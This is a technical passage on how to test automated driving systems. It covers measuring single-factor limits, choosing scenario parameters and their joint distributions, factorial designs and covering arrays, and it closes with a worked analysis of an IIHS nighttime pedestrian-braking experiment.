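| Hesitant braking for a pedestrian | 5 |
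| Unintended behaviour without a hazard | 2 |
| No unexpected behaviour | 5 |

Eight conditions produced risky behaviour. In one near collision, water droplets covered the lidar. Most of the wrong classifications involved pedestrians whom the camera failed to recognise, for instance because they were squatting or riding a skateboard. The lidar still detected them, but as stationary obstacles, so the sweeper tried to steer round them when it should have stopped and waited.

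The result shows that the method finds real weaknesses, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. Xing and colleagues chose the 20 conditions as typical examples, so we cannot assume that 40 per cent of all 87 would be risky. The sweeper was also slow and did not combine data from its camera and lidars, unlike many automated cars.

In Xing and colleagues' results, the sweeper behaved riskily when traffic barrels hid a pedestrian's legs, but only hesitated when the pedestrian also wore clothes of a similar colour to the barrels, even though the second condition sounds harder. They report one outcome for each condition, so the difference may be due to chance, but a tester should not assume that what looks harder to a person is harder for the system.

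### Measuring a single-factor limit

Most of the parameters found this way are described in words, such as "droplets on the lidar". To measure a limit, the tester has to put each one on a scale, such as the share of the lidar's cover that is wet.

The tester then sets the baseline and records every value in it, including those that will stay constant, such as the tyres and the software version. The tester runs the baseline a few times to confirm that the system works normally; Xing and colleagues ran theirs three times. Next, the tester raises one parameter in steps, repeats the run at each step because identical settings can give different results, and records the margin every time.

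The invented car from the braking example shows why the margin is worth recording. On a dry road by day, it detects a pedestrian at 50 m, and its margin falls as its speed rises:

| Speed | Margin |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 24.0 m |
| 70 km/h | 16.2 m |
| 80 km/h | 7.4 m |
| 90 km/h | −2.3 m |

A record of passes and failures places the limit between 80 and 90 km/h. A straight line between the last two margins crosses zero at about 88 km/h, which matches the exact answer from the braking formula. The tester should check that value with further runs and try a few speeds above it, in case the system fails at one speed and passes at a higher one.

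In a published example, Sun and colleagues simulated the shuttle following a lane and gradually increased the error in the reported positions of objects. At an error of about 0.47 m, the pass rate fell below their requirement of 99.7 per cent. They stopped there because they assumed that a system that fails at one level will also fail at harder ones, and so avoided at least 53 per cent of the planned tests of this parameter. Skipping those tests is justified only if the assumption holds, and Koopman's damp road and the sweeper's pedestrian both give reason to doubt it.

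A required pass rate also determines how many runs the tester needs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system passes at least 99.7 per cent of the time at one setting, a tester needs about 1,000 runs without a failure. That many runs are feasible in simulation but hardly feasible on a track.

### Why a limit needs its baseline

The limit of 88 km/h applies only on a dry road by day. With the same values as before for wet roads and darkness, the invented car has four different speed limits:

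| Baseline | Highest speed at which the car stops in time |
|---|---|
| Dry road, day | 88 km/h |
| Wet road, day | 65 km/h |
| Dry road, night | 65 km/h |
| Wet road, night | 49 km/h |

A report that this car "handles 80 km/h" is true for only the first of the four rows, so the report also has to state the baseline.

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association gives a similar calculation for the forces on a car in a bend. It treats a car as controllable if the car uses no more than 75 per cent of the available grip. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.75, this allows a sideways acceleration of about 0.56 G, where 1 G is the acceleration due to gravity. The tightest bend that Japanese design rules normally allow on a motorway built for 100 km/h uses 0.11 G at that speed, which leaves 0.45 G for anything else, such as a crosswind. On a wet road, only 0.12 G remains. The crosswind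 force a car could withstand in the bend on a dry road is therefore almost four times what it could withstand on a wet one, so a test done only in the dry would overstate the wet-road limit. The association therefore requires testers to evaluate these disturbances in combination.

### How the choice of parameters changes the result

A tester also has to decide how to describe movement. When another car cuts in, its speed and position change continuously, and a few numbers can only approximate them. De Gelder and Op den Camp studied how this choice affects tests under UN Regulation 157.

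The regulation governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which take over the whole driving task for part of a journey. These systems "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and simulations of a skilled and attentive human driver are used to determine which collisions are preventable. The simulations cover three types of scenario: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead moves out of the lane and reveals a slower one, or a vehicle ahead brakes. The regulation gives a set of parameters for each type but does not justify the choice.

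De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, compared simulations of recorded events with simplified versions of the same events. They took 362 cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways and simulated each with ten initial following gaps, from 0.2 to 2 seconds, for a total of 3,620 runs. They described the cut-ins in seven ways. The description closest to the regulation's uses the initial speeds of both vehicles and the other vehicle's sideways speed, and assumes that the other vehicle's forward and sideways speeds stay constant. Other versions add the other vehicle's acceleration, or treat the lane change as instantaneous. The last three use singular value decomposition to compress the whole recorded movement into three, four or five numbers.

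They ran every version with four models of a careful driver and three definitions of failure: a collision, a time to collision of less than 1 second, or a need to brake close to the car's limit. In the runs based on the full recordings, the models collided between 266 and 538 times.

To measure agreement, they used three figures. Recall is the share of failures in the recorded version that the simplified version reproduces. Precision is the share of failures in the simplified version that also occur in the recorded one. The F1 score combines them:

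F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision).

Suppose 100 recorded events end in failure, and the simplified version reproduces 80 of these failures but adds 40 false ones. Recall is then 0.80, precision is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73.

For cut-ins, adding the other vehicle's acceleration improved the F1 scores. Treating the lane change as instantaneous generally made the scores significantly worse, because the driver model had less time to react and failed in events it had handled in the recorded version. Compressing the data to four or five numbers generally gave the best scores.

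Errors in the opposite direction are more dangerous, because they hide failures. When a vehicle moved out of the lane, a description with constant speeds and an instantaneous lane change scored almost zero for two of the driver models because it missed so many of their failures. In scenarios with a braking vehicle ahead, the regulation's type of description also performed poorly in most comparisons, mainly for the same reason. One driver model failed 4,819 of the 4,820 recorded runs of these braking scenarios on two of the failure criteria, so a simplified version could hardly get the outcome wrong, and every description earned perfect scores for that model on those criteria.

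The scores depended on the driver model as well as on the scenario. De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore recommend that the regulation require manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters. Their evidence comes from driver models, not real automated driving systems, but it shows that one set of parameters may not suit every system.

*Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) also supports using more parameters. It describes a lane change by four points along the vehicle's path and starts the scenario a few seconds before the manoeuvre, whereas the regulation starts with the manoeuvre itself. The earlier start gives the system a chance to react to the first signs of a lane change.

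However, each extra parameter multiplies the number of combinations. With ten values for each, three parameters give 1,000 combinations and five give 100,000. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022) explain in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* that too few parameters oversimplify the scenario, while too many make it hard to estimate from data how often each combination occurs. Compression eases this problem, but each compressed number is a blend of speeds and positions at many moments, so a single-factor limit on it would not translate into kilometres per hour or metres.

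### When a missing parameter looks like erratic behaviour

Suppose two cars cut in at the same speed and distance, and one of them then brakes. A description that leaves out acceleration gives both events the same values. If the automated car avoids one car and hits the other, its behaviour seems inconsistent, although the situations were different.

Coarse categories have the same effect. According to the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, the sliding friction coefficient of a wet paved road ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. At 60 km/h by day, the invented car stops with 18 m to spare if the coefficient is 0.6, but needs 5.5 m more than it has if the coefficient is 0.3. If a test sheet recorded only "wet road, 60 km/h, day", these two runs would look identical and the large difference between their results would be unexplained, even though the car's response to friction is smooth. The coefficient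 for dry roads ranges from 0.5 to 1.0, so the car can stop in a shorter distance on a "wet" road than on a "dry" one.

Similarly, if a test sheet recorded only "pedestrian", the road sweeper would look unreliable, because its result depended on whether the person was squatting or had a skateboard.

Before calling a response non-robust, a tester should look for a missing parameter. It helps to log anything easy to measure, such as surface friction, the angle of the sun and the temperature of the tyres, and to plot the margin against each. The tester should also run the tests in random order. If all the slow runs are in the morning and all the fast ones in the afternoon, the tester may mistake the effect of a drying road or a sinking sun for an effect of speed. The tester can then hold a suspected parameter constant and repeat the runs. If the results now agree closely, that parameter probably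 explains the difference.

### Ranges and dependent parameters

The tester also needs a range for each parameter, and some ranges follow from rules. In Japan, authorities impose lower speed limits on motorways when the wind exceeds about 10 m/s, so the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association uses that wind speed as the upper bound for driving at 100 km/h. Wind speed and driving speed are therefore dependent, since stronger winds should coincide with slower traffic.

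Other ranges come from recorded traffic. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, set them so that events outside the range are acceptably rare:

(events per hour) × (probability that an event lies outside the range) = ε,

where ε is the chosen threshold. If a car meets two cut-ins an hour and ε is 0.001 per hour, one cut-in in 2,000 may lie outside. Many ranges satisfy this equation, because a tester can widen the range of one parameter and narrow that of another. They estimate the probability for all parameters jointly, without assuming that the parameters are independent. The resulting ranges still form a box, though, and its corners may contain combinations that never occur.

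An invented example with two parameters shows what goes wrong when a tester does assume independence. Suppose that half of all cut-ins happen when the automated car is travelling at 40 km/h and half at 120 km/h. The closing speed, which is how much slower the other vehicle is, is either 10 or 60 km/h:

| Car's speed | Closing speed | Actual share | Share if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 10 km/h | 50% | 45% |
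| 40 km/h | 60 km/h | 0% | 5% |
| 120 km/h | 10 km/h | 40% | 45% |
| 120 km/h | 60 km/h | 10% | 5% |

The last column is the product of the separate shares. It assigns 5 per cent of cut-ins to an impossible case, in which the other vehicle would have to be reversing at 20 km/h. It also gives only half the actual frequency of fast cut-ins with a high closing speed. If the car collides only in those fast cut-ins, the estimate of the remaining risk would be half the true value.

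Checking each parameter separately would not expose the error, because in both columns half of the cut-ins happen at each speed and 10 per cent have the high closing speed. De Gelder and colleagues criticise earlier work for comparing the distributions of speed and distance but not the correlation between them.

Choosing different parameters can remove the impossible cases. If the tester replaces the closing speed with the other vehicle's speed as a fraction of the car's, any fraction between 0 and 1 is possible at any speed. The frequencies would still need to come from joint data.

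The parameters of real cut-ins also depend on each other. In Japanese motorway data, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association found that the highest closing speed depends on the car's own speed, and that closing speed is correlated with distance. The other vehicle's sideways speed had only a weak correlation with the rest, so the association treats it as independent. It then estimates how often each combination occurs and counts those above a threshold as foreseeable. This excludes combinations that are absent from the data but would be included if each parameter's range were set separately.

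Statisticians often describe dependence with a copula, a function that links the separate distributions. For two parameters, the joint density is

f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) × f₂(x₂) × c(u₁, u₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the separate densities, u₁ and u₂ are the positions of the two values within their own distributions, from 0 to 1, and c is the density of the copula. If the parameters are independent, c is 1 everywhere. In the table above, the equivalent factor is 2 for the fast cut-in with a high closing speed and 0 for the impossible one.

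The Gaussian copula is the simplest common choice. It needs only one number to describe the dependence between two parameters (*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, 2025), but it can fit real driving data poorly. In *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models*, Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues (2025) fitted several models to nearly 18 million events from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars. In one scenario, drivers tended to leave a shorter time gap at higher speeds. The Gaussian copula captured this pattern poorly, giving too much probability to long gaps at high speed. In the other scenario, the distance between the model's samples and the real data was 11.8 for the Gaussian copula and about 1.7 for two more flexible models.

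The cars sent data only when their assistance systems detected a critical situation, so models based on these 18 million events estimate how often a combination occurs among critical events, not in ordinary driving. To obtain frequencies per hour of driving, a tester also needs to know how often critical events happen.

Combining sources can fill some gaps. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) combines ten years of US crash records with more than 34 million miles of recorded everyday driving. Police reports cover many severe crashes and note the light and weather, but they lack the continuous speed records found in the driving data, which include few severe crashes. However, a tester who takes weather from one source and speed from the other may lose information about how the two are related, such as how fast people drive in the rain.

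## Choosing which combinations to test

The number of possible tests quickly becomes unmanageable as a tester adds parameters. Ten parameters with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about two years of continuous simulation at one minute per run. The tester can run only a small share of them, and the failures found depend on how that share is chosen. In the designs below, the tester chooses every test before the first run, whereas search by optimization uses earlier results to choose the next test.

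### Changing one parameter at a time

The simplest plan is to run the baseline and then change each parameter alone. With ten parameters that have four values each, this takes 1 + 10 × 3 = 31 tests.

These 31 tests leave out more than half of the possible value pairs. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten parameters, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 value pairs, such as "wet road" with "night", for a total of 720. For any two parameters, the tests include the pair of baseline values, three pairs in which only the first parameter has changed and three in which only the second has. That is 7 of 16, or 315 of the 720 pairs. In the other 405, both parameters differ from the baseline, which is where failures in combination occur.

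One-at-a-time tests are still the right way to start. They need few runs, they measure the single-factor limits, and the cause of any change in the margin is obvious. But they can't show whether the effects of the parameters add up when several change at once.

### Full factorial designs and the interaction effect

A full factorial design includes every combination of the chosen values. The smallest has two parameters with two values each, and its four results are enough to calculate an interaction:

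I = m(both changed) − m(first changed) − m(second changed) + m(neither changed).

For the earlier example of a car at 40 or 70 km/h on a dry or wet road, the result is

I = −7.9 − 16.2 − 28.7 + 36.6 = −16.2 m.

The combination is 16.2 m worse than the two separate losses would predict. (Many statistics programs report half this figure, because they define the interaction as half the difference between the two effects of water.)

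Real margins vary from run to run, and an interaction combines the noise of four measurements. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ and the tester averages r runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of I is 2σ/√r. With σ = 1 m and three runs per condition, it is about 1.2 m, so an apparent interaction of 2 m could easily be due to chance.

A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen values, so the tester can estimate every interaction, including those among three or more parameters. It is the best choice when the tester has only a few parameters and already suspects that they interact. Three parameters with four values each need 64 tests, which might be feasible on a test track, but five parameters need 1,024.

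### Fractional designs

A fractional factorial design includes a balanced share of the full set, which saves tests but makes some effects impossible to tell apart. Suppose a tester wants to study water, darkness and a pedestrian's clothing, with two values each. The full design has eight tests, and half of it could look like this:

| Road | Light | Clothing | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Day | Pale | 24 m |
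| Dry | Night | Dark | 4 m |
| Wet | Day | Dark | 6 m |
| Wet | Night | Pale | −22 m |

The margins are those of the invented car at 60 km/h, in the version where reflections shorten its detection range on a wet road at night. Clothing has no effect on this car, but the average margin is 5 m with dark clothing and 1 m with pale clothing, so the tester would conclude that dark clothing adds 4 m. This design cannot distinguish the effect of clothing from the interaction between water and darkness, which is −8 m here. Statisticians call such effects aliased. The tester would have to run some of the other four tests to separate them.

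Larger fractions have less of this problem. Ten parameters with two values each have 1,024 combinations, and a standard fraction of 128 tests separates all single effects and two-parameter interactions from each other, as long as interactions among three or more parameters are negligible. A fractional design suits a tester who measures a continuous margin and wants to know how large each effect is. With only two values per parameter, though, the design does not test values between them, so tests on dry and wet roads would miss a car that fails only on a damp one.

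### Covering arrays

A t-way covering array is a list of tests that contains every combination of values of any t parameters at least once. It doesn't need to be balanced, because it is used to trigger failures rather than to measure effects.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that five tests are the fewest that can cover all pairs of values of four two-valued parameters. One such array is:

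| Test | Road | Light | Clothing | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Pale | 40 km/h |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Dark | 60 km/h |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Dark | 60 km/h |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Pale | 60 km/h |
| 5 | Wet | Night | Dark | 40 km/h |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values. The invented car fails only test 4. The failure requires a wet road, darkness and 60 km/h together, and the array happened to include that combination. A tester might blame pale clothing instead, because the only pairs unique to test 4 involve it. The car passed on wet roads at night (test 5), on wet roads at 60 km/h (test 3) and in darkness at 60 km/h (test 2), so the tester would rule out those pairs.

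A covering array therefore shows that a failure exists but often not what caused it. To find the cause, the tester has to repeat the failed test, changing one value at a time. Here, changing the clothing would make no difference, but changing any of the other three would make the test pass.

The array also omits the one of the 16 combinations that is hardest for a human eye, a pedestrian in dark clothing on a wet road at night in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. Testers can add such cases by hand.

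### How many tests coverage requires

Ten parameters with four values each have 720 pairs of values and 7,680 triples. There are 120 ways to choose three parameters, and each choice has 4³ = 64 combinations of values. A single test contains 45 pairs and 120 triples.

Two-way coverage needs at least 16 tests, because any two parameters have 16 value pairs and one test can contain only one of them. For the same reason, three-way coverage needs at least 64. To reach these bounds, the tests would have to cover all the pairs or triples without any repetition, and this becomes impossible as the number of parameters grows. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, list the best bounds known at the time. For parameters with four values, 16 tests are enough for two-way coverage of up to five parameters, and 64 are enough for three-way coverage of up to six. For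 ten parameters, the figures are higher:

| Coverage | Combinations to cover | Simple lower bound | Size of the smallest array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 720 | 16 | 19 to 24 |
| 3-way | 7,680 | 64 | 76 to 112 |
| 4-way | 53,760 | 256 | 304 to 508 |
| 6-way | 860,160 | 4,096 | 4,864 to 11,197 |

The upper figure in each range is the size of a known array, and the lower figure is a proven minimum. With three runs of each test, two-way coverage would take 72 runs, which is feasible on a track. Three-way coverage would take 336, and anything beyond that should be run in simulation.

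A random choice of tests does better than one might expect. Any given pair has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in a random test, so 24 random tests cover on average

1 − (15/16)²⁴ ≈ 79 per cent

of the 720 pairs, and a tester would need about 72 to cover 99 per cent. The covering array saves two-thirds of the tests at that level, and it also guarantees that no pair is missing. But if a programme has thousands of simulated runs anyway, random tests will cover nearly all the pairs without special effort.

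### How to build an array

Most tools build covering arrays by search. A simple version starts with a list of all 720 pairs. It generates several candidate tests, picks the one with the most pairs still on the list, crosses those pairs off and repeats until the list is empty. The first test crosses off 45 pairs, but the last few may cross off only one or two each. Another common method covers the first few parameters completely, then adds one parameter at a time and appends new tests for any combinations still missing.

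Some arrays come directly from a formula. Take four parameters with three values each, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Let a and b run through all nine pairs of these numbers, and set the four parameters to

a, b, a + b, a + 2b,

keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Any two of the four results determine a and b, so every pair of values appears exactly once. Nine tests then cover all the pairs, out of 81 possible combinations.

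When there are many parameters, a formula can produce a set of tests far smaller than a search would find. Grömping's *Towards Accessibility of Covering Arrays for Practitioners of Combinatorial Testing* compares two arrays that give four-way coverage of 1,051 three-valued parameters. The one produced by a formula has 1,051 tests, while the one from a commercial search tool has 30,777. Search is more flexible, though, and is often the only option when parameters have different numbers of values, as they usually do in driving.

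Grömping also warns that the ready-made arrays from NIST are often considerably larger than the smallest known. For example, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array of 3,713 tests for four-way coverage of ten six-valued parameters, but Colbourn and colleagues had an upper bound of 3,287 on the number of tests needed. The extra 13 per cent hardly matters in a fast simulator, but may matter if each run takes ten minutes.

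### Excluding impossible combinations

Some combinations can't occur, such as snow at 30 °C. The tester can't just delete the tests that contain them, because each test also covers many other pairs of values. Fögen and Lichter illustrate this in *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing* with a four-test array for an online checkout. If one test is left out, three pairs never appear.

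The tester writes rules that exclude impossible combinations before generating the array. Suppose the weather is clear, rain, snow or fog, and the temperature is −5, 5, 15 or 30 °C. A rule that excludes snow at 15 and 30 °C removes two of the array's 720 pairs of values. The generator then has to cover the remaining 718 without producing a test that breaks the rule, and the tester should report coverage as a share of those 718.

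Rules can also combine to exclude pairs that none of them mentions. If snow requires a temperature of 5 °C or less, and the test fleet uses summer tyres only at 15 °C or more, then no valid test can combine snow with summer tyres. A good generator detects such pairs, because otherwise it may keep trying to cover them.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) uses dependencies in this way to remove contradictory combinations from grids of lighting, obstacles and other conditions for camera-based systems. But a tester may also exclude combinations that are rare but possible. Some people do drive on snow with summer tyres, so the tyre rule suits a test fleet but not an assessment of what customers will encounter.

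A test may also fail to exercise the combinations it contains. Fögen and Lichter describe what they call input masking, in which an invalid input triggers an error message and the program never processes the other inputs. Similarly, if an automated car refuses to start in heavy fog, a test that combines heavy fog with a pedestrian in dark clothing and worn lane markings doesn't show how the car handles the pedestrian or the markings, but a coverage tool will still count those pairs as covered. Fögen and Lichter recommend separate sets of valid and invalid tests, so testers should put conditions outside the operational design domain in a separate set.

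### How many factors software failures involve

How large t should be depends on how many parameters must combine to cause a failure. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that all or nearly all of the software failures studied involved between one and six factors, a finding that dates back to a series of studies from 1999 to 2004. In one case, a medical ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. Neither condition was enough alone, so testing each value separately could have missed the fault, but any array with two-way coverage of suitable values would have included the pair.

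Fögen and Lichter list the results of these studies and later ones. The table shows the cumulative share of failures that a given number of factors was enough to trigger:

| Factors | Medical devices | NASA data system | Network security flaws | Average of seven data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 67% | 18% | 40% |
| Up to 2 | 97% | 93% | 62% | 76% |
| Up to 3 | 99% | 98% | 87% | 91% |
| Up to 4 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
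| Up to 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Up to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The medical data came from 15 years of product recalls, and the NASA data came from 329 bug reports on a large data management system. Two of the other data sets came from the Apache web server and the Mozilla browser, and only these two included failures that needed six factors. Pairs accounted for only 47 per cent of the failures in the least favourable data set.

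Fögen and Lichter added data on 212 bugs from a new life-insurance system. A single value triggered 162 of them, 40 required a combination of two values, six required three and four required four.

A t-way array will trigger every failure if none needs more than t factors, the chosen values include those that cause the failures, and the system behaves the same way every time. NIST calls four-way to six-way testing "effectively exhaustive", but qualifies this with "within reason". An older NIST page calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

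This caution is justified because the figures cover only failures that somebody noticed, reproduced and reported. A failure that needs eight conditions would occur rarely and be hard to reproduce, so it would be less likely to enter the data. The timing and order of events also matter constantly in driving, but Fögen and Lichter set aside 38 failures that depended on them because combinatorial testing varies inputs, not sequences.

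### Whether the finding carries over to driving

The ventilator example shows why a few factors are usually enough to trigger a failure in ordinary software. Programmers typically write conditions with one, two or three parts, and rarely with ten. The faulty code runs when all the parts are true.

A learned detector has no such limit, because many small effects can add up. The invented detector reports a pedestrian only if the score is above 0.50. Suppose the score is 0.70 in ideal conditions and each of ten adverse conditions lowers it by 0.021. Any nine of them leave the score at 0.511, but all ten reduce it to 0.49, and the detector misses the pedestrian. With two values per parameter, this ten-factor failure occurs in just one of 1,024 combinations, and even an array with six-way coverage may not contain it.

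A tester who recorded the score in one-at-a-time tests could predict this failure, because ten losses of 0.021 add up to 0.21, which exceeds the 0.20 available. When many effects add smoothly, measuring each one is therefore better than covering combinations. Covering arrays are more useful for abrupt failures with no warning in milder conditions, such as a planner switching to the wrong manoeuvre when two conditions coincide.

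*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, makes the related criticism that combinatorial testing assumes most failures come from interactions among a few perturbations. It adds that earlier uses of the method in deep learning aimed for diverse inputs without modelling how the perturbations jointly affect behaviour. A tester who has covered every pair of perturbations still can't predict the combined effect of five.

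The number of factors also depends on how the tester defines them. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) shows this for models that answer questions about images. If each altered version of an image is one value of a single parameter, two-way coverage requires testing every image version with every text version, but if the type of alteration and its severity are separate parameters, a smaller set of tests is enough.

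The number of tests needed for two-way coverage depends on how the tester defines the parameters. If four types of weather at four severities are treated as one parameter with 16 values, two-way coverage with four light levels takes 64 tests. If type, severity and light are three separate parameters, 16 tests are enough, but heavy rain, for example, may be tested at only one of the four light levels. A tester could correctly report 100 per cent two-way coverage in either case, so an assessor needs to see the list of parameters and values as well as the percentage.

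The tester also has to reduce continuous parameters to a finite set of values, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) states. A tester might choose speeds of 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h and friction coefficients of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Testing every combination of these values would miss a failure that occurs only between 52 and 58 km/h on surfaces with a coefficient between 0.35 and 0.45.

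Recent work on driving offers two partial remedies. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines two-way or three-way covering arrays with extra tests at the boundaries between ranges of values. It recommends choosing ranges that respect known regularities, such as lower friction being at least as demanding as higher friction. That rule is reasonable for braking, but Koopman's damp road suggests that it may not hold for perception. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes using a covering array to select an interval for each parameter, then randomly sampling a value from that interval, often according to how common the values are on real roads. Repeating the array with new random values gradually fills the gaps, but sampling by frequency will seldom pick rare values.

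Combinatorial testing suits the static parts of a scenario better than the moving ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) mentions it as a way to generate static configurations, such as road layouts, while traffic can move in too many ways to test exhaustively. An array can easily combine a wet road with a junction, but it can cover the ways another driver might hesitate there only if the tester first reduces the hesitation to a few numbers.

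Testing a combination once may not be enough. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) gives the example of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator in which pedestrians can move differently even when the tester repeats a run with the same random seed. If a combination leads to a collision in 20 per cent of runs, a single run has an 80 per cent chance of missing it. The tester needs 14 runs of that combination for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one collision. Repeating every test in a 24-test array 14 times takes 336 runs.

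### Coverage and failures found

*WM-Cov* (2026) measures how well a set of simulated drives covers the relevant conditions. It includes pairs because, it argues, driving failures often arise from context and behaviour together. Its score is

coverage = α × (coverage of single categories) + (1 − α) × (coverage of selected pairs),

where α is between 0 and 1, and the first term is a weighted average over features such as the operational design domain, the behaviour of road users and the type of failure.

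A combined score can hide the most important gap in coverage. The 31 one-at-a-time tests contain no pair in which both values differ from the baseline. They cover every single value but only 44 per cent of the pairs, yet they would score 72 per cent with α = 0.5 and all pairs included. An assessor should ask for single-value coverage and pair coverage separately.

Neither figure measures failures. *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that tests covering more of a network's neurons do not always detect defects better, so it judges a set of tests by the failures they expose. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) relays the criticism that combinatorial testing has no systematic way to determine which coverage is meaningful.

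According to the survey of generative AI, one combinatorial method needs far fewer tests and detects faults just as well. To check such a claim, a tester would need to compare the number of distinct failures the method finds per test with the number found by a random set of the same size on the same system. There is little public evidence of this kind for automated driving systems, so the case for covering arrays in driving still rests mainly on the counting argument and on experience with ordinary software.

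### A worked factorial design: clothing and street lighting

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports a full factorial experiment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. The institute tested automatic emergency braking, which is a driver assistance system and not an automated driving system, in three 2023 cars: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester.

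Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h at night while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or far side. The lighting at the crosswalk was 0, 10 or 20 lux on average, and the mannequin wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints
- white clothing.

Kidd and Spivey tested each car with low beams in every combination of two directions, three light levels and four outfits, for a total of 24 conditions. They added two high-beam conditions, one for each direction, with black clothing and no street lighting.

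The testers ran each condition up to three times. They stopped early if the car showed a pattern of not responding, slowed by no more than 3 km/h twice in a row, or slowed by at least 37 km/h twice in a row. This saved track time where the outcome seemed clear. The three cars needed 167 runs in total. The Honda hit the mannequin in 84 per cent of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88 per cent of 59 and the Subaru in 2 per cent of 53.

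For each run, Kidd and Spivey also calculated how much of its speed the car had lost before impact, where 100 per cent means that it avoided the collision. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the averages over both directions with low beams:

| Car | Light | Black | Jacket | Strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | 0 lux | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
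| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | 0 lux | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru | 0 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda's results contain the largest interaction. Starting from black clothing without street lighting, white clothing alone made no difference, and 10 lux alone raised the speed reduction to 9 per cent. Together they raised it to 95 per cent, so

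I = 95 − 0 − 9 + 0 = 86 percentage points.

Tests that changed one condition at a time from that starting point would have suggested that clothing makes no difference to this car, because it didn't slow for any outfit in the dark.

In the Mazda's results, the effect of the jacket changes direction. Compared with black clothing, the jacket improved the speed reduction by 23 points in the dark and 27 points at 10 lux, but worsened it by 22 points at 20 lux. Between 0 and 20 lux, the interaction is

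I = 62 − 53 − 84 + 30 = −45 percentage points.

Averaged over the three light levels, the jacket helps by about 9 points, but that average is misleading for anyone crossing a well-lit road. Adding the separate gains from the jacket and from 20 lux would also give a speed reduction of 107 per cent (30 + 23 + 54), more than a full stop, but with both, the Mazda lost only 62 per cent of its speed on average.

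Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for clothing with reflective strips, whatever the lighting. For the Mazda, changing the outfit alone would have revealed this at any light level, so it is a single weakness rather than a failure in combination. The calculation still gives a large interaction between strips and light, 0 − 0 − 84 + 30 = −54 points, but only because extra light can't help a car that doesn't respond. A tester therefore has to look at all four results before interpreting the interaction. For the Honda, the strips make a visible difference only with some street lighting, because without it the car didn't slow for black clothing either.

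Whether a failure counts as a "single weakness" depends on how the tester divides the parameters. Kidd and Spivey treated the outfit as one parameter with four values. If the colour of the clothes and the type of reflector were separate parameters, the experiment would be incomplete, because all the reflectors were worn over black. The strips may be a problem only against a dark background, where the system might detect disconnected pieces instead of a person. Kidd and Spivey suggest this explanation and leave open whether strips on fluorescent workwear, which road workers usually wear, would have the same effect.

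The high-beam runs have a similar limitation. High beams raised the speed reduction for black clothing from 0 to 40 per cent in the Honda and from 30 to 68 per cent in the Mazda. But Kidd and Spivey didn't combine high beams with other outfits or with street lighting, so the runs don't show whether high beams would help a car detect the strips.

Only the Subaru's results resemble a failure in combination as defined earlier, because the other two cars did badly even in the starting condition. The Subaru stopped for the strips at 0 and 20 lux and for every other outfit at 10 lux, but it hit the mannequin once when it wore the strips at 10 lux. This is weak evidence, because a single random failure in 53 runs would also fall on some combination and make that combination look unusually difficult.

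The severity of this collision is also unclear. The stopping rule implies that the Subaru had two runs in 25 of its conditions and three in the condition with the collision, so the 82 per cent is an average of five runs. Four of these were full stops, so in the fifth the car must have lost only about 10 per cent of its speed and hit the mannequin at about 36 km/h. IIHS reports that the car slowed by more than 80 per cent in the same run, which would mean an impact at about 7 km/h. The 10 per cent reduction fits better with the Subaru's average of 98 per cent over all its runs.

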